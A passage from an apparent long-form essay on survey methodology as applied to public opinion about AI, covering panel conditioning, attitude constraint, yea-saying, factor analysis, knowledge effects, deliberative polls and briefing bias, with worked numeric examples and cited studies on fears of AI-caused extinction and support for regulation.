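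Three larger studies have enough waves for Heise's formula. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* contains answers from a US sample interviewed six times between September 2024 and July 2025. The institute has made the data available without publishing stability figures, but an outside researcher could calculate them. *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,806 people in six European countries over three waves. It reports that people who trust political institutions, especially the European Union, are more positive about AI. *A four-wave longitudinal study on attitudes toward the use of AI* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 areas of use, including medicine, teaching and traffic. The published summaries of these two papers describe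 what predicts people's attitudes but give no figure for how consistently individuals answered.

None of Annenberg's questions about AI concerned extinction. The closest item in the Finnish panel was a statement that AI might take control of people, but Bergdahl and colleagues combined it with seven other negative statements and did not report it separately. Answers to that statement could be more or less stable than scores on the whole scale.

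For a question about extinction, it would also matter how lopsided the answers were. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned about human survival. If the pollster had asked the same people again and found 73% again, the share who were concerned both times would be:

0.73² + correlation × 0.73 × 0.27

A correlation of 0.64 means that 66% of the sample would be concerned both times, or about nine in ten of those who were concerned the first time. Even with a correlation of zero, 73% of that group would be concerned again, because most people say they are concerned. A report that "90% of worried Americans are still worried" should therefore be compared with 73%, not with 50% or zero.

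### When interviews create opinions

When researchers interview the same people repeatedly, the first interview can affect the second, an effect called panel conditioning. Converse supposed that many respondents had never thought about the issue before and would not think about it again until the next interview. If they do keep thinking about it, the panel gradually stops resembling the public. *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) describes one possible mechanism, the "cognitive stimulus hypothesis", in which a question prompts people to reflect on a subject and the reflection changes their attitude.

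In Annenberg's spring wave, Ruth would have answered 14 questions about AI, including one on data centres in her area and another on household utility costs. She may have had no view on data centres and said "neither". A month later she notices a headline about a data centre and electricity prices, which she would have skipped if nobody had asked her about data centres. By the summer she is opposed. Her opinion is real and she can give reasons for it, but she formed it because she was in the survey.

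Annenberg's data can't rule out conditioning as the explanation for the 12-point rise in opposition. Comparing the panel with people who had not answered the spring questions would help test this, but the summer wave included only 79 such people. The margin of error for a group that small is about 11 points, even without allowing for weighting. Pew, which uses a different panel, also found that views of data centres had become more negative, so conditioning is unlikely to be the main cause, although Pew's panel members also take surveys repeatedly.

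Conditioning can affect the stability of answers as well as the totals. If the first interview leads people to form an opinion, their second and third answers will agree more closely than their first and second. The six Tübingen waves would be a good place to look for this. But rising correlations between successive waves would not prove that the interviews caused the rise, because Americans who were never interviewed were also hearing more about AI during those ten months and may have been forming opinions too.

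To separate the two, a pollster needs people who haven't been asked about AI before. One way to get them is to split the panel at random before the first wave, ask one half about AI and the other half about another subject, and then ask everyone about AI in the second wave. If 61% oppose data centres in both halves, the earlier questions didn't change the total. If 61% oppose them in the half asked twice and 54% in the other half, being asked before added 7 points to the opposition. The pollster should also compare how many people say "not sure" or "neither", since the first interview may have given people opinions on both sides that cancel out in the totals.

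## Do the answers fit together?

Pollsters can also look for opinions by comparing one person's answers to different questions asked on the same day. If the answers show constraint, knowing one helps predict the others.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards. Even if the two answers were unrelated, 63% of the sample (0.73 × 0.86) would have said yes to both. An advocate who says that Americans want standards because they fear extinction needs to show that support is higher among the concerned than among everyone else. If support were 93% among the concerned and 67% among the rest, for example, overall support would still be 86%, and the correlation between the answers would be 0.33. Even if every concerned person supported standards, the correlation could not exceed 0.66, because many unconcerned people would support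 them too.

### Predicting one opinion from another

This kind of constraint concerns a single moment. Converse also defined a second kind that concerns change over time, which is the probability that a change in one attitude would require the person to change another. Suppose Ruth became convinced that AI could never cause extinction, but her support for the testing bill did not weaken. Her two answers would then be unconstrained in the second sense, no matter how well they had matched before.

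Little of this constraint comes from logic. Nobody can consistently want higher spending, lower taxes and a smaller deficit, yet Converse reports that Americans who wanted more welfare services were also keener than others on cutting taxes. People may not notice a conflict until they think about both ideas together. Converse describes an experiment in which McGuire scattered logically related statements through a long questionnaire for students. When the students filled it in again a week later, their answers were more consistent, although nobody had pointed out the connections. Answering a long survey about AI might likewise make people's answers to a later survey more consistent.

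Converse thought that most constraint was social. A few people combine ideas into a package, and others learn from them which ideas belong together, often without learning why. The packages can look arbitrary to outsiders. Visitors who knew the Amish were surprised that the Shakers, another plainly dressed sect that had withdrawn from the world, loved labour-saving machines. People have had less time to learn a package of ideas about AI than about taxes. Someone may want both a ban on superintelligence and more AI in hospitals without having heard that the two are supposed to conflict.

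To measure constraint, Converse compared people running for Congress in 1958 with a national sample from the same year. The table gives the average strength of the correlations, ignoring their direction.

| Correlation between | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

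Candidates' answers on domestic and foreign issues were slightly more strongly correlated than ordinary people's answers on different domestic issues. Achen's objection applies here too, because vague questions weaken correlations. If each question had a reliability of 0.5, opinions that correlated at 0.46 would produce answers that correlated at only 0.23. The researchers also adjusted some questions for the candidates, so part of the gap between the two groups may come from the wording.

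### One attitude or two

Factor analysis is a way of working backward from the correlations among many answers to a few underlying attitudes, called factors, that could have produced them. Each statement has a loading, which is its correlation with its factor. If a single factor lies behind two answers:

correlation between answers = loading of one × loading of the other

If the two answers have different factors behind them, the analyst also multiplies by the correlation between the factors.

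An invented example uses four statements: AI will improve medicine (loading 0.8), AI will make the country richer (0.6), AI will destroy jobs (0.7) and AI could cause human extinction (0.5). If people have one general attitude to AI, the two statements about dangers load negatively on it. If people have separate attitudes to benefits and dangers, the example assumes that these correlate at −0.2.

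| Pair of statements | One general attitude | Separate attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and wealth | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Jobs and extinction | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Medicine and jobs | −0.56 | −0.11 |
| Medicine and extinction | −0.40 | −0.08 |
| Wealth and jobs | −0.42 | −0.08 |
| Wealth and extinction | −0.30 | −0.06 |

If people have one general attitude toward AI, those who expect better medicine will tend to dismiss the danger to jobs, but if hope and fear are separate attitudes, we can predict almost nothing about people's fears from their hopes. A single scale from hostile to enthusiastic would give people with strong hopes and strong fears, like Ruth, the same middle score as someone who chose "neither agree nor disagree" for every statement. Separate scales for hope and fear would show that she feels both strongly.

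Psychologists have built several standard scales to measure attitudes towards AI, but they disagree about whether to measure one attitude or more than one. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) has 12 positive statements, such as that AI can provide new economic opportunities, and 8 negative ones, such as that organisations use AI to spy on people. Its creators advise against combining the two sets into one total, according to *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2025). The five-item Attitude towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI) also has separate scores for acceptance and fear. But in *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) introduced the 12-item ATTARI-12, on which answers essentially range along a single dimension from negative to positive.

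Both results could be right, because the scales cover different things. The GAAIS includes many particular consequences of AI, and a person can reasonably believe both that AI creates economic opportunities and that it helps people spy. The ATTARI-12 measures thoughts and feelings about AI as a whole, which is harder to like and dislike at the same time.

Yea-saying could also make one attitude look like two. Suppose that everyone has a single attitude to AI, that each answer has a loading of 0.7 on it (negative for fearful statements), and that each answer also has a loading of 0.5 on a general tendency to agree. Then:

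two hopeful statements: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.74

a hopeful and a fearful statement: −0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.24

Without yea-saying, the correlations would have been 0.49 and −0.49. An analyst who found 0.74 and −0.24 might well conclude that hope and fear were separate. Even if nobody had any attitude to AI, every pair would still correlate at 0.25, so a survey with only fearful statements would seem to show a general fear of AI. Including reversed statements reveals the problem, because only yea-saying makes people agree both that AI will improve medicine and that it will not. The ATTARI-12 has equal numbers of positive and negative statements for this reason.

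A shorter version lacks that protection. Gnambs, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, asked 1,083 Germans nine questions about AI in work, healthcare and education, all worded positively. A model with only one attitude fitted the answers badly, but a general attitude accounted for 67% of the variation that the nine answers had in common. Scores for work and education correlated at 0.69, and those for healthcare and education at 0.51. So these Germans had a general leaning on AI and also distinguished between its uses. Gnambs and colleagues checked for repeated, middling and extreme answers and found little sign of careless answering. But without negatively worded questions, they couldn't separate enthusiasm for AI from a tendency to agree with whatever is asked. The 67% may therefore be too high.

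### Where fear of extinction belongs

People who worry about extinction might be the same people who worry about jobs and privacy, or they might be a separate group. We can't tell which from the percentage of people who hold each worry. In Anthropic's survey, more people worried about job loss than about AI going rogue. That could happen if everyone who worried about rogue AI also worried about jobs, or if the two worries were unrelated.

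The ATAI offers a clue because its fear score combines three statements: that the respondent fears AI, that AI will destroy humankind, and that it will cause many job losses. Researchers summarise how closely such answers move together with a figure called Cronbach's alpha, from which one can recover the average correlation among *k* statements:

average correlation = alpha ÷ (*k* − (*k* − 1) × alpha)

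In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy*, the fear score had an alpha of 0.66, so its statements correlated at about 0.39 on average. The fears are only loosely related, and the correlation between fears about extinction and fears about jobs could be weaker than the average.

Extinction seems closer to other kinds of physical or social harm. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults. It combined a statement that AI is likely to cause human extinction with three statements that AI may harm, respectively, the respondent, people in the USA and future generations. The alpha was 0.88, which implies an average correlation of 0.65 between the statements. But the three statements about harm have almost the same wording, which may have raised the average. If they correlated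 at 0.8 with one another, extinction would have correlated with them at about 0.5 on average. Agreeing with any of the four statements meant seeing a risk, so yea-saying probably raised the correlations further.

Published correlations between fear of extinction and concern about privacy are hard to find. Anthropic could calculate one from its data, since its respondents all chose from the same list of harms.

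### What goes with support for regulation

People's hopes for AI poorly predict their views on regulating it. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 US adults in May 2021. They measured four broad values: individualism (people should look after themselves without interference), egalitarianism (groups should be more equal), aversion to risk in everyday life, and distrust of technology. They also asked respondents whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported using it, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it.

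People who expected benefits from AI were much more likely to support using it. But expected benefits explained little of the support for government regulation. The researchers' model explained 20.1% of the variation in that support, which fell only to 19.0% when they removed the direct influence of expected benefits, but to 8.4% when they removed that of the four values. Support for regulation was therefore not simply the opposite of enthusiasm for AI. Older and more conservative people were less keen on both AI and government regulation of it, while people with higher incomes tended to favour both.

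People who distrusted technology were less supportive of using AI, as one would expect, but egalitarian and risk-averse people were more supportive, although those values usually go with suspicion of new technology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. Yea-saying could also explain the result, since people who agree with any statement about their values may also say yes to AI. But it can't have dominated the answers, because people who said they distrusted technology would then have been more supportive too.

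Fears predict support for restrictions much better than hopes predict opposition to regulation. Bullock and colleagues estimated how support for slowing AI development, and for banning some advanced AI, varied with each attitude among people who were alike in other measured respects. The table gives the difference in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in each attitude.

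| Attitude | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No clear difference |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

On the survey's seven-point scales, support was about 0.8 points higher for slowing AI and about 1 point higher for bans among people whose perceived risk was 1.6 points higher. Demographic traits and familiarity with AI explained 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

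The result for trust in government is more fragile. On its own, trust in government hardly correlated with support for either policy. It predicted support only after the researchers adjusted for trust in companies and AI systems, which people who trust government also tend to have. Two of the measure's three questions were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so it partly measures whether people believe regulation would work.

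Perceived risk may also have predicted support for bans better than support for slowing AI because of how the statements were worded. All three statements about bans favoured them, while one of the three about slowing AI opposed regulation. The Sentience Institute, which ran the survey, reports that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development and that 37% agreed with the statement opposing it. If both figures are shares of the same people, at least 8% agreed with both statements.

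However, most people were not simply agreeing, and their answers to the three statements about slowing AI showed some real constraint. The alpha for those statements was 0.77, which implies an average correlation of about 0.53 after flipping the answers to the reversed statement. Even if answers to the other two statements correlated perfectly with each other, the flipped answers would have to correlate with them at about 0.29 on average. If people had simply agreed regardless of content, that correlation would have been negative.

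Asking people to choose between two proposals avoids the problem of agreement. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. They varied these features at random so that they could calculate how much each one affected people's choices.

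Proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two features. In roughly 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, which makes the overall gap smaller. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, but it did not vary with left-right ideology.

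Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that opinion on AI governance has an underlying structure, partly because the preference for safety was about equally strong for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. But the same averages could arise if different people chose safety in each area. Rapoport (1978) made a related criticism of Converse's correlations, which describe consistency across an electorate, not how one person's ideas depend on one another. Comparing each respondent's choices across the three areas would provide better evidence. Even then, a person in a hurry might look very consistent by choosing "people's safety" every time because it sounds good.

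### Judging each use on its merits

Low constraint can be a sign of careful thought. Someone who wants AI to read medical scans but not to choose bombing targets may have considered both uses. The two answers will look inconsistent only to an analyst who expects people to be either for or against AI. *Tool, Threat, Tutor, Talk, and Trend* reports that people in the original GAAIS research favoured AI for work with large amounts of data, such as astronomy, and disliked it for tasks that need human judgment, such as psychological counselling. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents had no clear preference between government and company rules for AI at work, but preferred government rules for policing and warfare.

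Other evidence is less flattering to the public. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked about six uses of AI, including medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and weapons, and the public's views were broadly similar across the six. The views of 425 master's students who had just taken an AI course varied much more from one use to another. The students also differed from the public in age, income and values, so the course may not explain the difference.

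Converse considered a similar defence, that people whose answers don't follow the usual patterns may each have a personal system of beliefs that makes sense to them. He replied that such people should at least give the same answers two years later, and many did not. The same test would work for answers about AI. If Ruth supports AI in drug research and opposes it in hiring, and says so again in six months, she probably distinguishes between them for a reason. If both answers change, that explanation is much less plausible.

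### Modelling stability and constraint together

In *A Dynamic Discrete Choice Approach to Attitude Stability and Constraint*, Nepaul and Stern (2026) combine the two tests in one statistical model. They attribute the variation in each attitude to people's known characteristics, permanent differences between individuals, events that affect everyone, and temporary shocks. In their model, a shock to one attitude can affect others by the next period. This effect is much closer to Converse's definition of constraint over time than a correlation between answers given on the same day.

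Neither of their applications concerns AI. The British one used repeated interviews with 86,816 people between 2014 and 2019, covering people's sense of duty to vote, trust in members of Parliament, satisfaction with democracy, confidence in their ability to take part in politics, and belief that the political system responds to them. The American one covered party and ideological identification, along with attitudes to immigrants and to spending on the military, welfare and the environment.

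A correlation from one survey can mislead because it blends differences between people with changes within each person. In the British results, people who generally felt more capable in politics also tended to feel a stronger duty to vote. But when someone's confidence in their political ability rose unexpectedly by one standard deviation, their sense of duty fell by about 0.25 standard deviations a month later.

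In the American data, party and ideological identification were fairly stable. The four issue attitudes were unstable, with 66% to 82% of their variation coming from volatile sources, and changes in one attitude had only small effects on the others. Nepaul and Stern doubt that many people hold true attitudes on these issues. But they acknowledge that the volatile part mixes shifting considerations with random error and differences in how people use the answer scale, so they can't use the model to decide between Zaller and Feldman's account and Achen's.

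To show which attitude influences which, the model relies on the assumption that shocks to different attitudes at the same moment are unrelated. That assumption would be risky for AI. News of the Anthropic researcher's resignation in September 2026 could have made people more afraid of extinction and more favourable to regulation on the same day, without either change causing the other. Applying the model to AI would require interviewing the same people many times at short intervals, with at least one question each about hopes, fears and regulation.

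## Does knowing more change the answer?

Ruth supports the testing bill without knowing how a chatbot works or which companies the bill would cover. She might change her mind if she knew. Researchers can study how knowledge affects answers like hers by comparing people who already know more with people who know less, using a statistical model to predict how a better-informed public would answer, or informing people and then asking them.

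In their overview of the research, Dreksler and colleagues conclude that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, but can also be more concerned about certain risks. But "understanding" covers several kinds of knowledge. Someone can use a chatbot every day without knowing how it works, or pass a quiz on machine learning without having heard the argument that AI could cause extinction.

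### People who use AI

In its summer 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center separated people who had used AI many times in the past month from those who had used it less and those who had not used it at all.

| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to harm the country over ten years | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Expect it to harm employment | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Expect it to harm privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |
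| Say government has done too little to regulate it | 71% | 70% | 63% |

Heavy users were far less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country, yet they were just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. They differed mainly in their hopes for AI. In the spring, 72% of heavy users expected AI to be good for medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. So heavy users probably still think the dangers are real, but see more benefits to weigh against them. On regulation, the 8-point gap between non-users and heavy users could be due to chance in groups of this size.

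Using AI may reassure people, but people who expect it to do harm may also avoid using it. The share of non-users rose from 16% to 21% between the two waves, and nearly all the respondents were the same people, so some had probably stopped using it. Annenberg could learn more by checking whether people who started using AI between the waves became more hopeful.

### Self-ratings and test scores

People who rate their own AI skills highly tend to like AI, according to *MAILS -- Meta AI Literacy Scale* (2023), which introduced a questionnaire for such ratings. One explanation in the paper is that people who like AI spend more time on it and become more competent.

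Self-ratings can also include the attitude a researcher wants to explain. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) describes a mismatch between teachers' self-ratings and their test scores. One self-rating statement was "I am always cautious about the misuse of AI technology." A scale with statements like that would correlate with concern about AI even if knowledge made no difference. The type of knowledge matters too. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people with a better understanding of AI ethics found uses of AI less acceptable. Practical skill had no clear relation to how acceptable people found personal uses, although skilled people were more confident in their judgments.

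Tests with right and wrong answers avoid some of these problems. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found across seven studies that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite. So did all 36 insurance executives whom the researchers asked which customers they would target. Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems more magical to people who don't understand it. In one experiment, low scorers were keener than high scorers to give AI tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, but less keen to give it tasks such as checking facts.

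In a study of 1,000 people on Prolific, those who scored lower on a 17-question test were more willing to use AI, even though they were also more afraid of it. Each extra correct answer went with a fear score 0.09 points lower on a seven-point scale. Someone with 15 correct answers would score about half a point lower on the fear scale than someone with 10, and test scores explain only about 1% of the variation in fear.

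This seems to be the closest published research comes to linking tested knowledge with concern about extinction, and it isn't very close. Only one of the four statements in the fear score was about AI turning against humans. The others were about people losing their humanity, becoming obsolete and losing the ability to connect with each other. Tully and colleagues report only the combined score.

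Yea-saying, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, may explain some of the result, since low scorers also agreed more strongly that AI seems magical and fills them with awe. It can't easily explain the experiment with editorials and fact-checking, because people in that experiment chose between a human and an AI.

There is more reason to doubt the finding about how much people had used AI. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed the answers of 401 people on Mechanical Turk about five kinds of AI tool. The odds of ever having used image generators, health apps and other less common tools were 32% lower for each standard deviation higher people scored on the test. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the odds were only 6% lower, which could be chance, although a different set of statistical controls gave a clearer link. Inouzhe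 Valdes concludes that low scorers had tried a wider range of tools. But people who click through a survey without reading would create the same pattern, because they do badly on tests and claim to use obscure apps.

The weak correlations in these findings and Annenberg's can't be chained together, because the people who produce one may not be the people who produce the other. Low scorers tend to use AI more, and people who use AI more tend to expect less harm, yet Tully and colleagues found that low scorers were more afraid.

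The Wisconsin surveys add little on extinction, but they suggest that knowledge is linked more to specific suspicions than to general distrust. In the 2020 survey by Calice and colleagues, 82% of people who got at least six of the nine factual questions right distrusted Facebook to protect their data, compared with 68% of those who got three or fewer. Trust in university scientists was about the same in both groups. The published results do not compare the groups' views on the risks of AI.

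Surveys compare people by education, a rough substitute for knowledge. In 2020, 82% of graduates expected AI to have unintended consequences, compared with 57% of people with no education beyond high school. Much of that gap arose because more graduates took a side. Among people who took a side, 95% of graduates and 85% of the less educated group expected unintended consequences. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues found that 48% of each group called AI very or extremely risky for society. However, 61% of graduates supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 39% of the less educated group.

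### What experts think

AI researchers know far more about the technology than the public does, and in 2023 they gave lower estimates of the risk. Kestin and Soares cite a survey in which 1,321 researchers put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. In a Rethink Priorities poll that year, the American public put the chance of extinction alone at a median of 15% and a mean of 26%. The researchers' estimates were lower even though their question covered more outcomes and set no deadline.

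Knowledge may not be the reason. People who are convinced that AI is very dangerous may decide not to build it, and researchers are probably less likely than the public to write 50% when they mean "don't know". Among experts, those who know more can also be more concerned. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, the least concerned were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Those ideas may have alarmed the others, or people who were already worried may have looked for them.

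### Predicting what an informed public would say

If people who know a lot about AI are also richer, older or better educated, their answers alone would be a poor guide to what the whole public would think with the same knowledge. The political scientist Scott Althaus tried to solve this problem in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), using American election surveys. He fitted a model that predicts people's opinions from their knowledge and demographic traits, and that allows knowledge to affect different groups differently. He then set everyone's knowledge score to the highest value, left their other traits unchanged, and averaged the predictions. This changed many poll results and sometimes reversed the majority.

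Suppose a poll on the testing bill gives these invented results:

| | Share of the public | Share of the group who know a lot | Support among those who know little | Support among those who know a lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-graduates | 60% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Graduates | 40% | 60% | 60% | 50% |

The following model reproduces the table, with *K* equal to 1 for people who know a lot and 0 for others, and *G* equal to 1 for graduates and 0 for others:

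support = 60 + 20*K* − 30*KG*

Overall, 60% of the public supports the bill. Setting *K* to 1 for everyone gives 80% support among non-graduates and 50% among graduates:

simulated support = 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68%

If the pollster had counted only the people who know a lot, support would have been 60%, because two thirds of them are graduates. The simulation gives non-graduates their proper weight.

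The method assumes that a non-graduate who learned more would come to think like the non-graduates who already know a lot. This assumption fails if the two groups differ in ways the model leaves out. Suppose learning about AI never changes anyone's mind, but supporters and opponents of the bill differ in how much they read about AI. Of every 1,000 non-graduates, 640 support the bill and 360 oppose it. If 160 of the supporters and 40 of the opponents read up on AI, support is 80% among the 200 who know a lot and 60% among the rest, as in the table. Similar differences in reading could produce the graduates' figures. Teaching everyone about AI would then leave support at 60% rather than raise it to the simulated 68%.

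Adding more demographic traits to the model would help only if they captured why some people had learned more. Ruth might read about AI because she fears for her brother's job, and few surveys would record that.

Yea-saying can also make knowledge seem to change opinions when it doesn't. If people who know little agree with any safety measure that a pollster describes, the simulation removes some of their agreement, and the change looks like an effect of knowledge. The result also depends on what the quiz covers. A public that knew everything about hallucinations might give different answers from one that knew everything about how companies test their models.

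A published simulation of this kind on AI risk is hard to find. Calice and colleagues' survey has most of what one would need, but only 24% of respondents got six or more answers right. An analyst would therefore have to predict the views of a fully informed public from a fairly small group.

### Briefing people before asking

Informing people before asking their views avoids having to guess what they would think if they knew more. Researchers at the University of Maryland do this with what they call public consultation surveys. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 3,610 registered voters read about AI and several proposals for regulating it. They rated arguments for and against each main proposal before giving their own view. In the program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults read much the same material.

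One proposal was to make AI programs pass tests before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. Respondents read five arguments on each side, rated the proposal from 0 to 10, then said whether they favoured or opposed it. The table shows the share in favour of this and other proposals.

| Proposal | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test decision-making AI before use | 81% | 79% |
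| Audit decision-making AI already in use | 77% | 78% |
| Make companies disclose how they trained it, on request | 72% | 74% |
| Label deepfakes | 83% | 80% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% |
| Treaty against lethal autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% |
| New federal agency for AI | 74% | Not asked |
| Treaty and international agency for large-scale AI | 77% | Not asked |

The results for testing, audits and disclosure hardly changed. The 7-point fall in support for the weapons treaty is larger than chance would normally produce, but the researchers surveyed registered voters in the first year and all adults in the second, and drew them from different opt-in panels. Overall support for testing was steady, but it rose from 76% to 84% among Republicans and fell from 88% to 81% among Democrats.

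In 2024, at least 37% of respondents must have found arguments on both sides convincing, since 86% were convinced by the first argument for testing and 51% by the first argument against it. Zaller and Feldman would expect this of people with mixed considerations, although a tendency to agree with any statement could also produce it. By 2025, an average of 63% found the five arguments against testing convincing, up from 56%, but support for testing had barely changed.

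Some of the support was also lukewarm. In 2024, 81% favoured testing, but only 71% rated it above 5, where 5 meant "just tolerable". At least a tenth of the sample therefore favoured testing but rated it no better than tolerable.

Only the proposal on large-scale AI dealt with extinction. Respondents read that some experts fear AI could escape human control, that others consider this unrealistic, and that more than half of the experts in one survey saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including extinction. Afterward, 77% wanted the United States to work toward a treaty. Nobody asked them how likely they thought extinction was, so the result shows only what informed people would want done about the risk.

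A more general weakness is that the researchers did not measure what the briefing changed. In 2025, nobody answered the policy questions before reading it, and no comparison group went without it. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence* sets the Maryland results beside an ordinary poll, conducted by the University of Massachusetts Amherst in April 2025, in which 58% agreed that government should strictly regulate AI, 17% disagreed and 24% chose neither. The Maryland survey offered no middle answer, so its results are easier to compare with those of the people who took a side in the Massachusetts poll. Of those people, 77% agreed, close to the 79% who supported testing in the Maryland survey. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it gives no sign that reading the arguments did much to change the balance of opinion.

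Views still differed by education after people read the same briefing. In 2025, 93% of those with a postgraduate degree favoured testing after reading it, compared with 75% of those with a high school education or less. Either the less educated group took in less of the briefing, or the groups differed in something other than information.

### Deliberative polls and a lecture at Harvard

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, which gives people more time to consider an issue. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, then bring participants together to read balanced material, talk in small groups with a moderator and put questions to experts. The participants then answer the original questions again. A citizens' assembly is similar, but usually has fewer members and ends with joint recommendations.

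The researchers should also survey a control group that doesn't take part, because news can change opinions during the same weeks. Suppose concern about extinction rises from 60% to 70% among participants and from 60% to 66% in the control group. The researchers can then attribute only 4 of the 10 points to taking part. A deliberative poll held in September 2026 without a control group would have been almost impossible to interpret.

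Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held such an event in October 2023 on how AI chatbots should behave, with more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Before-and-after results from a random sample that deliberated about extinction from AI are hard to find.

Kestin and Soares collected answers before and after their March 2026 event at Harvard. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on the book. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes questioning Soares and raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

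About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both surveys for 89 of them. The average estimate among these 89 of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them (54) chose the same percentage range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

| How much they had heard about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
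|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who had heard least changed their answers most, as you would expect if the arguments were new to them. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so the fall in that group may be due to chance.

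The study also shows how badly comparing people who know more with people who know less can mislead. Before the talk, people who had heard a lot about the subject gave about the same estimates as people who had heard little, so a researcher with only those answers might have concluded that learning about the arguments makes no difference. After the talk, people who had already known more gave lower estimates than the others, because those who had heard little had become more worried. A researcher who saw only this second survey might have concluded that knowledge reassures people.

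But we can't infer from the rise what the public would think if it knew more. These people had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title, and their estimates were high from the start. The study had no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although they answered anonymously. Kestin and Soares did not test what anyone had learned, and they ran the second survey immediately, so the effect might have faded within a week. A talk by someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated might have moved the same newcomers in the other direction.

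### Who writes the briefing

University of Maryland researchers take more care over balance than a single speaker can. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), experts from each side of the debate reviewed the survey's text to make sure it was accurate, balanced and included the strongest arguments. Such reviewers would probably have caught the suggestion in the California Chamber of Commerce's poll that SB 1047 was aimed at small startups.

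Not every choice in a briefing can be neutral. Before the arguments about testing begin, Maryland's briefing describes the tests as similar to those the government requires for new drugs. The first argument in favour makes the same comparison, while the first argument against is that AI programs are "nothing like new drugs". Respondents had already read one side's analogy as background information. The supporting arguments also contain more vivid stories, including one about people who lost their homes after a faulty program wrongly accused them of fraud, though this may be because supporters simply have better examples. But respondents also read in the background text that AI could save lives and add several trillion dollars to the world economy, which helps the opponents.

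The wording of even an accurate statistic can favour one side. The briefing on large-scale AI says that more than half of experts in a survey saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. If the median is 5%, as in the 2023 survey of researchers, it is equally true that at least half put the chance at 5% or less. Readers could find the first wording alarming and the second reassuring.

A pollster can measure how much it matters who writes a briefing by randomly assigning respondents to read one by a bill's supporters, one by its opponents, one that both sides agreed on, or none. Suppose support is 74% after the supporters' briefing, 48% after the opponents', 61% after the joint one and 60% with no briefing. At least 26% of people would then answer differently depending on which side's briefing they read. The joint briefing could still have had an effect despite the small difference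 between 61% and 60%, because it might have persuaded similar numbers of people in each direction.

The pollster should also give every group a short quiz on facts that both sides accept. If the joint briefing raised quiz scores but left support unchanged, ignorance of those facts probably hadn't produced the original majority. If the supporters' text raised support without raising scores, it persuaded people without teaching them much. Asking everyone again three months later, with no new briefing, would show whether either effect lasted.

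## Do people take their answer from their party?

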